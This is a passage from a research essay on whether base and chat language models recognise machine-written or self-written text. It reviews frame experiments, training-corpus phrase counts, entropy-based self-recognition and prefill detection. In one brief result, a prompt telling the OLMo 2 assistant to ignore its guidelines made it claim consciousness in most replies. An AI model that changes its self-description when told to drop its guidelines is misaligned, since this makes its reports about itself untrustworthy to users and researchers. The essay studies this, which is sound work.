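P(s | context) = p(s₁ | context) × p(s₂ | context, s₁) × …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are its tokens. This takes a single pass through the network and can measure probabilities far too small for sampling. Jones and colleagues relied on it for most of their experiments because it was cheap, while noting that repeated sampling comes closer to what one wants to know.

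However, this method measures only one wording in one place, so a tiny probability doesn't show that such statements are rare. Suppose that "a language model wrote this page" has a probability of one in ten million at each point in a text. If 5,000 other wordings are about equally likely and the text has 1,500 places where they could appear, the model will make some such statement in about half of its continuations.

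Direct reading is more useful for comparisons. The experimenter can measure the probability of the same sentence after two different texts, along with that of a control such as "a retired teacher wrote this page". If one text makes both sentences more probable, it probably just makes remarks about authors more likely in general. Šekrst also compared matched sentences, "I feel anxious today" and "I run on GPUs today", and warned that a model may give a high probability to a sentence it would never produce.

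The collection procedure is meant to avoid raising the question of who wrote the text. A prompt such as "This page was written by" raises it, so the continuation shows only which author the model predicts when prompted for one.

Researchers are also developing ways to estimate rare outputs without either method's limits. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found that methods that search for suitable inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero. Their method avoids many of these failures, but they tested it on single tokens in models of at most four layers, which is much simpler than estimating the probability of a sentence that can be worded in thousands of ways.

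### Scoring the continuations

The count depends on what qualifies as a statement. Each case needs at least two labels, one for grammatical person and one for whether the text asserts the claim about itself or only narrates it.

| Example | Person | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe's introduction reads "I am a language model, and I made up this dish" | First | Assertion |
| A robot in a story announces "I am a language model" | First | Narration |
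| A character learns that a language model wrote her husband's letters | Third | Narration |
| After a break, the text remarks that the passage above is output from GPT-2 | Third | Assertion |

The last example is about the text in the context, but counting only sentences with "I" would miss it. The robot's line may not be about that text. Narrated statements still belong in the record because they can also express an inference.

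A program can search for likely phrases, but its rules can easily distort the result, as Šekrst found. Applying the rules to whole continuations instead of first sentences changed about a fifth of the labels for the OLMo 2 base model. The order of the rules also mattered, because a reply could match the patterns for both hedging and denial. In one part of the study, the prompt quoted a sentence such as "I am conscious" and asked what had generated it. The program labelled 72 of the final assistant model's continuations as assertions, but when Šekrst read them, all 72 had merely repeated the quotation.

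Someone therefore has to read every hit, preferably without knowing which model or opening it came from. Šekrst checked 452 passages that the program had flagged as references to AI and found 19 false alarms, nearly all using "model" in another sense. A search can also miss real references. Šekrst's narrowest pattern, which looked for stock phrases, missed "No, I'm just a computer", and a search might miss a ghost story's reference to its author if the only wording is "the thing that predicts me".

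Reading a few of the remaining continuations won't catch many overlooked statements. Even if 300 of them contain none, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent, five times a hit rate of 2 in 1,000. It is better to start with a broad search for words such as "machine", "program", "generated" and "predicts", and let human readers discard most of what it finds. The same search can be run on Talkie's output, where any passage that seems to be about a language model is almost certainly a false alarm.

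## Changing the frame and tracing the words to the training data

Counting responses to neutral openings can show how often a base model attributes the text to an AI, but not why. An experimenter can investigate this by asking the same question in different frames, or settings, such as a plain question, a story or a report. If the model has worked out what it is, some sign of that should remain when the frame changes. If it only continues each kind of text in the usual way, its self-description will change with the frame. The experimenter can also search the training data for the wording of the self-description to see where the model could have learned it.

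Šekrst did both with two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have released checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The questions were mostly about consciousness, so the results are only indirect evidence about authorship.

### One question in five frames

The main part of the experiment uses ten claims, among them "I am conscious", "I am in pain right now" and "I am made of parameters". Each one appears in five frames:

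- The plain frame is a question followed by a space for the answer.
- In the fiction frame, someone in a story puts the question to a chatbot, and the continuation supplies the chatbot's reply.
- The quotation frame gives the claim as a sentence in quotation marks and stops after the words "was generated by".
- The third-person frame begins a report of how "the model" responded to the question.
- The negated frame states "You are a system with no inner life whatsoever" and then asks the question anyway.

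These ten claims are among the forty items. For twelve others, Šekrst compared the probabilities of a few possible next words. Ten more are sets of matched sentences, and the last eight are chat prompts used only with the post-trained models.

Šekrst sampled 25 continuations for each claim in each frame, or 1,250 per checkpoint. The 34 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and 32 of the OLMo 2 base model run from before the first training step to the end of training, for a total of 82,500 continuations. Following a model through training helps address the objection that a base model fails to describe itself only because it is incompetent. If incompetence were the cause, the failure should fade as the model improves.

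The model's task is not the same in all five frames. The plain and negated frames contain the same question, addressed to "you", and differ only in the premise, so Šekrst treats that pair as the strict comparison. In the fiction frame, even a model that could identify itself correctly would have to write a chatbot's line of dialogue.

### What the base models wrote

Pythia-410M generated a claim to be an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations, or 0.15 percent. Šekrst read all 62 and judged every one accidental. The "you" in the question nearly always referred to a person, such as someone discussing meditation or an interviewee answering a reporter.

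The OLMo 2 base model made such first-person statements more often. It made none at the checkpoint after the first billion tokens of training, but they had appeared by 147 billion, and each checkpoint from then on produced between 6 and 45 per 1,250 continuations. The number didn't grow further, although training continued to four trillion tokens. Of the 765 first-person statements, 74 percent came in the fiction frame. They appeared in about 7 percent of the fiction continuations and 0.8 percent of the plain ones. Third-person references to an AI, such as "the chatbot replied", appeared in 29 percent of all continuations.

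Šekrst concludes that the model had learned to write about machines that talk about themselves but had not learned to speak as one. That seems right for this model, though the prompts exaggerate the contrast. Three of the five frames mention a chatbot, a model or a system, and "was generated by" also suggests a machine. A continuation about the chatbot is just staying on topic, so the 29 percent figure doesn't measure how often OLMo 2 brings up AI unprompted. The plain frame, by contrast, usually doesn't suggest a machine, and in ordinary text most answers to such questions come from people.

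The flat curve counts only partly against the objection from incompetence. It shows that more text didn't help a model with one billion parameters, but a larger model might still do better.

The matched sentences give a similar result without any question or story. At the end of pre-training, OLMo 2 assigned sentences like "I feel anxious today" about three times the per-token probability of sentences like "I run on GPUs today". Some of that gap may come from the rarer vocabulary in the second kind, but the gap is still consistent with a model whose "I" refers to a human unless the text indicates otherwise.

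### What the chat template adds

To compare models, Šekrst divides the number of continuations with a first-person AI statement by the number with a third-person reference to an AI. The ratio was 0.008 for Pythia-410M over its whole training run and 0.058 for the final OLMo 2 base checkpoint. After post-training, OLMo 2's ratio was 1.95, and the share of continuations in which it called itself an AI had risen from 1.8 to 33.8 percent.

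The finished OLMo 2 assistant often called itself an AI, but not consistently. When asked plainly whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 replies, usually in stock phrases about being an AI language model. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it said yes in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25, with birdsong and jogging in the park.

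Chat models normally read text in a chat template, which uses special markers to show whose turn it is to speak. Šekrst reran the post-trained models on the same plain text that the base model had received. Without the template, the finished assistant called itself an AI in only 5.2 percent of continuations, and the ratio fell from 1.95 to 0.17. Post-training therefore roughly tripled the ratio on plain text, and adding the template multiplied it by more than eleven. In the negated frame, removing the template reduced denials of an inner life from 92.0 to 48.8 percent, slightly below the base model's 53.6 percent.

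Plain text is an unfamiliar input for a chat model, so Šekrst treats this result as a limit on how much the format contributes, not as a clean measurement of training alone. Still, much of the assistant's self-description evidently depends on a signal that an assistant is speaking.

Larger chat models show a related effect when asked who wrote a message. In a study by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with probability 0.77 when the message was in the assistant's slot of the conversation and at most 0.07 when the same message was elsewhere. Seven of the 25 models studied made this distinction, all without needing evidence from the prose. A model can therefore claim authorship confidently and consistently based only on a label.

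Base models don't usually receive a chat template, but one that has read example dialogues in midtraining may react to plainer chat formatting, such as speaker names or messages separated by blank lines. A simple test is to take the text that came before an AI-authorship statement, remove anything that looks like a chat, and sample many continuations of both versions. If the statement becomes much rarer without the chat formatting, it was probably chatbot convention.

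The effect of post-training isn't limited to OLMo 2. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) reports on a 48-item questionnaire given to 206 open models, including 67 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version. It concludes that post-training adds a permitted inner life, with traits such as warmth, and suppresses first-person claims to experiences that the model will still attribute to others. But as Šekrst points out, the base models could answer only with a number on a scale. The study therefore can't show what a base model would write about itself if left to continue freely.

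### Where the phrase occurs

Šekrst then counted how often the relevant phrases occur per billion tokens in four collections of text. The Pile is Pythia's training corpus, and Dolma v1.7 stands in for OLMo 2's pre-training data. The other two, both from OLMo 2's post-training, are an instruction mixture of example dialogues and a preference mixture of better and worse replies to the same prompts.

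| Phrase | Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Instruction mixture | Preference mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I am a language model" | 0 | 0.03 | 41 | 146 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The last row is a control, an ordinary human phrase that is fairly common everywhere. The first phrase is nearly 10,000 times as frequent in the instruction mixture's example dialogues as in Dolma. It occurs 1,737 times in the mixture's roughly 0.65 billion tokens and 742 times in Dolma's 2.6 trillion. Šekrst estimated the sizes of the two post-training mixtures from character counts, but an error of 10 percent would hardly affect a difference this large. The preference mixture includes rejected replies as well as chosen ones, so its count doesn't show that human or automatic judges favoured the phrase.

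The models' predictions changed at the same stage. Šekrst compared six possible next words after "As an AI language model, I don't have". At the final base checkpoint, "access" had 96 percent of the probability among the six and "feelings" had about 0.1 percent. The base model was completing the sentence as ordinary English, where people often write that they don't have access to something. After training on the example dialogues, "feelings" rose to 25 percent.

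Šekrst had predicted that OLMo 2 would learn the assistant's formula from the web and Pythia would not, because Dolma is newer than the Pile and contains some chatbot transcripts. But OLMo 2's probability for "feelings" stayed near zero through all four trillion tokens. Šekrst's explanation is that the phrase appeared in the web data, but far too rarely to become anyone's default way of speaking. According to Šekrst, pre-training text mostly describes machines that speak, while post-training text is written as the machine's own speech.

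The counts support the part about post-training much better than the part about the web. Phrases that report a machine's speech, such as "the chatbot said", occur 1,415 times in Dolma and 138 times in the Pile. But Dolma is almost seven times larger, so the rates are close, at 0.54 and 0.36 per billion tokens. The single phrase "I am an AI" occurs 1,795 times in Dolma, more than all the reported-speech phrases combined. Some of those 1,795 will be lines of dialogue in stories and articles, but the count alone can't show how many.

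### How new the web text was

A further problem with the failed prediction is that OLMo 2 did not learn mainly from Dolma. Šekrst acknowledges that Dolma v1.7 is a proxy. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens in the model's actual pre-training mixture come from DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web collection. That collection comes from web crawls from 2013 to 2022, according to *DataComp-LM* (2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so almost none of this text can contain its replies. Even in Dolma, the last web crawl in the original release dates from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, according to *Dolma* (2024).

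Pythia and OLMo 2 therefore both learned almost entirely from text written before assistants like ChatGPT were common. Because OLMo 2's training data didn't include years of chatbot output from the web, we can't infer from the flat curve that such output would leave a base model unaffected. OLMo 2 could still imitate the trope by writing a chatbot's lines in a story, despite training on little text from modern chatbots, so older fiction and journalism about talking machines must have been enough.

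AI text has become much more common on the web since those crawls. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimates, from 5.1 million web pages and after correcting for AI detectors' errors, that the share of pages containing text written or edited by AI rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24 percent in August 2026. Many publishers presumably delete openings like "As an AI language model", so that phrase may have spread more slowly. But a base model trained on recent pages will have far more AI text in its training data than OLMo 2 did, some of it labelled as such. That could make the model better at both imitating assistants and recognising AI text.

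Midtraining can have a quicker effect. The midtraining mixture of *Olmo 3* includes 1.1 billion tokens of example dialogues from Tülu 3, the dataset from which OLMo 2's instruction mixture also derives. If the phrase is about as frequent in both versions, it appeared roughly 2,900 times during the Olmo 3 base model's midtraining alone, about four times its count in all of Dolma. Šekrst's finding that base models lack the formula probably doesn't apply to such a base model.

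An informal experiment with a much larger model supports the same conclusion. The LessWrong post *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant* describes 150 continuations from DeepSeek V3.1's base model. The prompt stated only that a conversation between a human and GPT-5, Claude-5 or Grok-5 followed. In one continuation, the simulated GPT-5 said "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings". In another, the model first added that the conversation had taken place in Boston in 2017, and the simulated GPT-5 said it was conscious. The prompt was the same both times, but the base model wrote the rest of the frame itself and then produced a self-description that suited it. The post shows selected transcripts, so it gives no rate for either answer, but it shows that a recent base model can produce the assistant's formula as a chatbot's natural reply.

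Šekrst counted phrases in the Pile and Dolma with a search tool called infini-gram. The tool's documentation, *API Endpoint*, also lists an index of OLMo 2's actual pre-training mixture, so anyone can now check how good a proxy Dolma was. For newer text, infini-gram-mini's *API Endpoint* offers an index of a web crawl from January 2025. Counting the phrases in both indexes would show how often they appear in OLMo 2's pre-training data and how quickly they have spread.

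### What a phrase count misses

A search for exact words can't find paraphrases. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report from other model developers, gives an example from keeping test questions out of training data. Several mathematics problems from a test had entered the data in Chinese translation, some with the question also changed. They shared almost no word sequences with the originals but still taught the answer.

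The search tool from *OLMoTrace*, which looks for longer matches, has the same weakness. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code after renaming the variables. Each new name broke the match into shorter pieces that many other documents also contained. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, the tool ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Changing the names in a ghost story would cause a similar problem.

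Genre is even harder to search for. A model can learn from a novel how a character discovers that she lives inside a computer, even if the words "language model" never appear in the book. The Pile contains no instance of "as an AI language model", but it contains "I am an AI" 95 times and surely many stories about robots. So a count of zero rules out that the model copied that exact wording, but it could still have borrowed the idea.

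There is also a difference between how common a phrase is overall and how common it is in a particular place. A model predicts the next words from the context, so the relevant quantity is closer to

P(statement | passage of this kind) = passages of this kind followed by the statement / all passages of this kind.

A remark about GPT-2, for example, is very rare on the web as a whole but may be quite likely after a sentence that repeats twenty times. A rate per billion tokens doesn't show this difference. To estimate how likely a remark is in a particular context, researchers would have to collect passages with that context and read what follows them. infini-gram can help collect them, since it finds documents in which two phrases occur within a set distance of each other (100 tokens by default). One could search for "this story" near "language model" and then sort the results into fiction,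 chatbot transcripts and discussions of machine text.

### How much a changing answer proves

The OLMo 2 base model's first-person statements depended heavily on the frame, as one would expect from imitation. In this experiment, that is only weak evidence against self-location.

The main reason is that the models were given human-written prompts and saw little of their own output. Each prompt was a line or two by Šekrst, and each continuation stopped after 60 tokens, so the context never held a page of the model's own text with the errors that might reveal a machine author. A model that treated the prompt as human writing was correct. The quotation frame comes closest to a question about authorship, but a person wrote the quoted sentence too, so "an AI" would have been the wrong answer.

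Small base models may also be unable to answer any question consistently. None of the ten claims concerns a fact stated in the prompt, so there is no way to tell whether changing the frame affected the model's view of itself in particular or its ability to answer questions at all. Denial rates at the final OLMo 2 base checkpoint differed by 43.2 percentage points between frames, but the program counted any continuation containing a word like "no" or "don't" as a denial, even when a human character was speaking. Šekrst therefore uses these rates only for comparison.

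The study is also limited by model size, since its largest model has 1.4 billion parameters. Šekrst doesn't claim to settle anything about far larger systems. Janus's reports of how much the GPT-4 base model could infer about a writer suggest that authorship inference, at least, may need a more capable model.

Giving the same answer in every frame wouldn't prove self-location either, because the model could have been trained to do so. A developer could write example dialogues in which the assistant gives one fixed answer in all five frames, and a model trained on them would pass the test without having learned anything about itself. A base model could consistently give the opposite answer, "a person wrote this", without such training, because people wrote most of its training text and that guess is almost always good. A consistent answer across frames is therefore evidence of self-location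 only if the answer also changes when the author changes.

### Asking about authorship

The frames are easy to adapt. Each version begins with the same passage, a page or two long, and then adds a few words that prompt the model to name an author. These prompts raise the subject of authorship on purpose, unlike the neutral openings used to measure how often statements arise. They should still avoid words such as "AI", "model" and "generated", which appear in some form in several of Šekrst's frames.

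| Frame | Words added after the passage |
|---|---|
| Plain question | "Q: Who wrote the text above? A:" |
| Story | "Marta had read the text above twice, and now she knew who wrote it. It was" |
| Quotation | "The reviewer copied out the first paragraph of the text above, which is the work of" |
| Report | "Library catalogue entry for the text above. Author:" |
| Contrary premise | "A retired teacher wrote the text above. Q: Who wrote it? A:" |

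The experimenter runs every frame on passages by people and passages by a machine, then compares the two within each frame. If f is the frame, a suitable measure is

D(f) = log odds(AI author | machine text, f) − log odds(AI author | human text, f).

Suppose the odds that the model names an AI after a plain question are 1 to 50 for machine text and 1 to 100 for human text. In the story frame, they are 1 to 500 and 1 to 1,000. The model names an AI far less often in the story, but D is log 2 in both frames, so the answer gives the same information about the author. If the odds were 1 to 50 for both kinds of text after the question and 1 to 500 for both in the story, D would be zero, and the answers would depend only on the frame.

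The contrary premise, that a retired teacher wrote the page, also leaves D unchanged if it lowers the odds of an AI author tenfold for both kinds of passage, whatever the prose is like. Including the reverse premise, that a computer program wrote the text, helps because a model that simply agrees with its prompt will accept both premises to the same extent for both kinds of passage.

Two additions would fill gaps in the original design. The first is a control question, asked in the same five frames, about something the passage plainly states, such as the name of the narrator's brother. If the model's answer to that question changes between frames, a change in its answer about authorship means little. The second is to include passages the tested model wrote alongside passages from a different model, so that the same frames can also test for self-location.

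The phrase search should start from the words the model produces. If the model often writes "a language model wrote this story", researchers can search its training data for that sentence and its obvious variants, and read the surrounding text. Finding it at the end of many chatbot-written stories would point to chatbot convention. Authorship inference would fit better if the sentence appeared mostly in articles that discuss samples of machine text, since the model could have learned from those articles what such text looks like.

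## Changing who wrote the text while keeping its subject

Varying who wrote the text tests a base model's statement that an AI wrote it more directly than varying the frame, which changes the question but not the text. The experimenter gives the model passages on the same subjects written by a person, by another language model and by the model itself, lets it continue each one, and counts how often it writes that an AI produced the text.

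### Building matched passages

A simple way to match the passages is to take several hundred pages written by people and keep only about the first hundred words of each. The tested model and a second base model each continue every opening for a page, and the person's own continuation is the third version. All three versions share a subject, an opening and a format. The experimenter cuts them to the same length and has the tested model continue each one several times.

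Many recent web pages contain AI text, so it has become harder to be sure that a person wrote a given page. Pages from before 2020 avoid that problem, but the model may have memorised them. Paying people to write new pages under supervision avoids both problems but costs more.

The second model should also be a base model, because a chat model's answers differ from a base model's text in tone and layout as well as authorship. Both models need the same sampling settings. A sampler that discards unlikely tokens removes the rare word choices that people make, and a reader could notice their absence without knowing anything else about the writer.

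Some machine passages will already contain an AI-authorship statement before the counting starts. One statement makes another more likely, so the experimenter should drop any passage, machine or human, that already contains one. This makes the test slightly conservative, because it discards the passages in which the model reacted early.

### How genre can produce a false signal

The passages should include AI-themed texts, such as robot stories and essays about chatbots, and neutral ones, such as recipes and travel writing. Someone who doesn't know who wrote each passage should label it, and the experimenter should compare rates only within a genre.

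To see why, suppose that a model makes AI-authorship statements in 40 percent of its continuations of AI-themed texts and in 2 percent of its continuations of neutral texts, whoever wrote them. Suppose also that half of the model's own samples are AI-themed, perhaps because someone picked the branches, but only a tenth of the human texts are. Pooling the genres gives these rates:

own text: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 2 = 21 percent

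human text: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8 percent

The pooled ratio is 3.6, which looks like recognition, even though the ratio within each genre is exactly 1. The pooled ratio would still help someone who knew only that a statement had occurred, since AI-themed pages in this collection are more often machine-written. But anyone judging a real statement can read the page and see its theme, and the statement then gives no further evidence about who wrote the page.

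Now suppose that, in neutral texts, the statement that an AI wrote the text appears in 6 percent of the model's continuations of its own pages and 2 percent of its continuations of human pages. The likelihood ratio is 3, and genre can't explain it. If a neutral page was equally likely to be by a person or by the model, the statement raises the odds that the model wrote it to 3 to 1. The statement's absence is only very weak evidence that a person wrote the page, because the statement is missing from 94 percent of continuations of the model's pages and 98 percent of continuations of human pages.

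A signal of this size is also easier to detect in neutral texts. By the usual approximation, distinguishing 6 percent from 2 percent takes about 370 independent continuations of each kind. Detecting the same four-point rise in AI-themed texts, from 40 to 44 percent, takes about 2,400 because the theme already produces so many statements. The AI-themed texts are still useful because they show how many statements the theme alone can account for, and because many of the best-known examples come from texts like these.

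### What another model's text adds

A higher rate after the model's own pages could reflect either authorship inference or self-location. The second model's pages help to separate the two. If the rate is 2 percent after human pages and 6 percent after either model's pages, the tested model is responding to something that machine texts have in common, which is only authorship inference.

Suppose instead that the rate is 9 percent after the tested model's own pages and 6 percent after the other model's. Detecting this difference takes about 1,200 continuations of each kind. The tested model might be locating itself, or its prose might be more obviously mechanical than the other model's. Having the other model read both sets of pages can rule out the second explanation.

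| Reader | Rate after model A's pages | Rate after model B's pages |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 percent | 6 percent |
| Model B, if A's pages are simply more mechanical | 9 percent | 6 percent |
| Model B, if each model responds most to its own pages | 6 percent | 9 percent |

Even if each model responds most to its own pages, self-location isn't the only possible explanation. Models can usually predict their own text easily, so a model that had learned to associate predictable prose with machines would respond most strongly to its own text without representing itself as the writer.

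### Whether base models can recognise an author

Published experiments cover parts of this design. A small test by Janus comes close to an author swap in a large base model, though both authors were human. Janus gave the GPT-4 base model a comment by Gwern, added the words "comment by", and checked the probabilities for the next token. The model assigned about 92 percent to Gwern's name. When Janus repeated the test with another researcher's comment on the same LessWrong post, the correct first name got only about 6 percent, behind three wrong guesses.

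In the second result, the researcher's name was about 1,100 times as probable after that researcher's comment as after Gwern's. Comparing the same name's probability after two texts cancels out how famous the name is, as a likelihood ratio should. For davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff, the factor was about 4. This suggests that the ability to identify authors grows quickly with a model's capability, though two comments are very little data and they differed in content as well as style.

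The amount of text matters too. In *impressions from base gpt 4*, Janus reports that the model tended to mistake Janus for a more typical member of the same social circles when samples were shorter, but that these errors mostly disappeared after enough good text. An author-swap test with one-paragraph passages might therefore miss an ability that would appear after a page or two.

More recent systems can identify people on a much larger scale. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* describes agents that search the web and match pseudonymous accounts to real people within minutes. Unlike these agents, a base model continuing a page has only its weights and the page to work from.

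A base model also has less evidence for identifying the author when the author is itself. Gwern had posted more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong, and the GPT-4 base model's training data probably included many of them, but it contained nothing written by GPT-4. Quoted samples from GPT-2 and GPT-3 could help the model infer authorship, but to recognise its own writing, it would have needed something else, such as a comparison with its own predictions.

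A base model can be wrong when it attributes text to an AI. Gwern once used the GPT-4 base model for a dialogue about an unpublished essay, and the model eventually generated a statement that Gwern smelled like GPT-2, possibly because Gwern's name often appears near discussions of language models. The subject may have produced the attribution, as in the pooled-genres example, though by then the context also contained the model's own text.

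### How little it takes to detect machine text

Recognising that some machine wrote a text doesn't require a capable model. Nassif and Cooper's *Telescope* scores a text by averaging the probability a model assigns to each token being immediately repeated. This average tends to be lower for machine writing than for human writing. Nassif and Cooper applied the score to SmolLM-360M, which has only 360 million parameters, using human web pages and machine-written documents from its own training data.

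The score separated the two with an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.952 for ordinary surprise. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. These collections may differ in subject and style as well as authorship, but the method also did well on many other datasets.

Most of the signal was local. On another dataset, restricting the model's context to the latest token lowered the AUC only from 0.995 to 0.897. The score therefore doesn't depend mainly on contradictions a careful reader would notice, such as a dead brother pouring tea. In Pythia-2.8B checkpoints, the pattern in the model's own output appeared early in training and then levelled off.

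Having written the text doesn't seem to help a model with this kind of detection. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) found that small and partly trained models were the best all-round detectors of other models' text. Being about the same size as the writer or sharing its training data wasn't critical.

In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama-3-8B. The classifiers came close to their best performance with as few as 10 to 100 labelled texts. Classifiers trained on one generator's text also worked on another's, with average AUCs between 0.93 and 0.99. Text from a Llama model was only slightly easier to recognise than text from GPT-4 or Mistral. The classifiers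 therefore detected machine authorship in general. Human text that an AI had edited heavily also scored closer to machine text than lightly edited text did.

In all of these studies, however, people used the model as a measuring instrument. They calculated the score or trained the classifier, and chose the cutoff. A network's activations can contain a difference that its answers don't reflect, as Laubrock found in open base models.

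### What the Situational Awareness Dataset found

*Me, Myself, and AI* introduced the older Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024. It directly asks models more than 13,000 questions to test what they know about themselves and their circumstances. All 16 models scored above chance, including the base models, though chat models did better than the base models they came from. The benchmark also tests whether a model can recognise its own text.

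Owain Evans, who worked on the dataset, says in the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that the GPT-4 base model beat chance on quite a few of the tasks. In one task, it had to describe itself and its situation in detail, and the prompt didn't mention AI. Evans expected it to answer as a human would, perhaps as a programmer called Bob who lives in Chicago. Sometimes it did, but 15 of its 20 answers discussed AI.

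Some of those 15 answers included "I'm a neural network" or a similar statement, but others seemed to come from a human who talked a lot about AI, and some were computer code. Evans describes them as incoherent. With only 20 samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent.

Evans thinks imitation is the more likely explanation. Questions about how someone got into their present situation, and in what stages, resemble what people ask an AI more than what they ask each other, so the model may just have predicted the usual reply. Evans still finds the result surprising, because the model's training data ended in 2021 and presumably contained few such exchanges. The result suggests that a base model can connect a faint hint to a small part of its training data, so prompts that seem neutral need checking.

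The self-recognition questions don't settle this either. Evans describes them as asking models to distinguish their own text from human text, not from another model's, so a model that could recognise machine writing in general would pass. Researchers could test the long-form result by putting the questions after matched human and machine passages and seeing whether the share of answers about AI changes.

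### Confidence on a model's own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested for self-recognition by measuring the entropy of a model's predictions instead of asking it questions. If the model recognises text as its own, it should predict what follows more confidently, so entropy should be lower.

Five open chat models each answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and what causes earthquakes, and then each read all of the answers. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. Because all five both wrote and read answers, the result can't come from one model writing unusually predictable text.

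The gap increased with model size, from roughly zero for models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion. A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. The chat format strengthened the effect. In a broader comparison, the median entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, which is near certainty, and 1.74 nats on web text, equivalent to choosing between five or six equally likely tokens. But that comparison changes the author, genre and format together, so it is weaker evidence of recognition than the matched answers are.

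The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no gap when given the same five sets of answers. This is weaker evidence about base models than it appears, because the base model hadn't written any of the answers. Those labelled as Llama's own came from the chat version, which was trained from the base model.

The measurements on OLMo-3 don't have this problem. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested four successive checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model, and each checkpoint read both text it had generated and text from other models.

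| Checkpoint | Entropy on its own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference |
| After training on example dialogues | Lower in the assistant's slot, higher in the user's slot and in plain text |
| After training on preferred and rejected replies | Lower in all three formats |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower in all three, by a wider margin |

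The example dialogues and preference pairs came from other sources, so the model didn't need to train on its own output to acquire the effect. This complicates the explanation that base models fail to recognise themselves because pre-training never exposes them to the consequences of their outputs. Training on the example dialogues didn't expose the model to those consequences either, yet the gap appeared in the assistant's slot. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the way developers select the replies may matter more, or the fact that post-training usually trains only the assistant's side of the conversation. Reading dialogues isn't enough to produce the effect, since the OLMo-3 base model had already read over a billion tokens of them in midtraining.

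The base model showed no gap, which is the best available evidence against self-location in base models. But the texts were answers to short factual or open-ended questions, where oddities have less room to accumulate than in a long story. A base model that recognised a machine's writing might also expect more mistakes to follow, which would make its predictions less confident rather than more, and average entropy could miss this reaction.

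### Why low entropy can mislead

Part of the effect in chat models seems to come from how they process surprise. Asvin G. and Lindsey added one token at a time to a fixed text and measured how the model's entropy changed. With S for the token's surprise, H for the entropy before it and ΔH for the change in entropy, they found approximately

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β.

The number a measures how much the entropy of the next prediction changes when a token is more or less surprising than expected. For example, if a were 0.2 and β were zero, a token with a surprise of 3 nats instead of the expected 2 would raise the entropy by about 10 percent. The value of a was similar in the base and chat models. But β was close to zero for the base model and strongly negative for the chat model in a chat format, where the chat model's predictions became more confident even when a token was exactly as surprising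 as expected.

They also found a representation of surprise in the network. When they grouped activations by how surprising the latest token was and averaged each group, the averages formed a smooth curve. Pushing the activations towards the high-surprise end raised the model's entropy, and pushing them the other way lowered it. The network also represented entropy itself, but altering that representation had almost no effect. The base model showed similar curves for both quantities, so it has representations it could use to compare a text with its own predictions. These results don't show that it uses them to work out who wrote the text.

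When the Llama base model continued web text at a low temperature, its entropy fell steadily as it wrote. Its entropy stayed roughly flat at T = 1 and rose at a high temperature. A simpler explanation for the fall than recognition is that low-temperature sampling fills the context with likely tokens, and predictable text usually continues predictably. An experimenter could easily mistake this growing confidence for the model recognizing its own text. Low-temperature text also tends to become repetitive, so it could prompt the kind of remark about GPT-2 that GPT-3 used to make after a loop.

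### Detecting a planted opening

Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested a more explicit kind of recognition, in which a chat model judges whether the start of its reply is a prefill, meaning text that someone else wrote. The test relies on the chat model favoring a topic before it replies. Given an open request such as "Think of a food", the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B chose the same topic in a large share of 50 replies, while the base version's choices varied much more. A prefill about some other topic raised the chat model's entropy but lowered the base model's, probably because it narrowed an otherwise open choice.

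The chat model then had to answer a request and report whether the beginning of its answer was a prefill, which it could often tell. To find out how, the researchers replaced what the model had stored while reading the request with what it stores for a different request. In all eight topics, they could make the model report a prefill where there was none. In five topics where it had correctly detected a prefill, they could make it report none by making the stored request match the planted text. The probability of reporting a prefill started between 0.56 and 0.99 in these five topics, and fell to below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the other.

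This worked even when they made the replacement after the answer was complete, so the model seems to compare its stored intention with the text only when it has to give a verdict. The surprise representation wasn't involved. Low entropy and an explicit report are therefore separate kinds of recognition, and a test of one can't replace a test of the other. A base model continuing a ghost story receives no request and commits less firmly to a topic, so it would have little to compare the text with.

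### When a chat model claims a text

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it or someone else had written one-sentence summaries of news articles. Llama gave "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. The method came from Ackerman and Panickssery, who had found self-recognition in a chat model but not in its base version.

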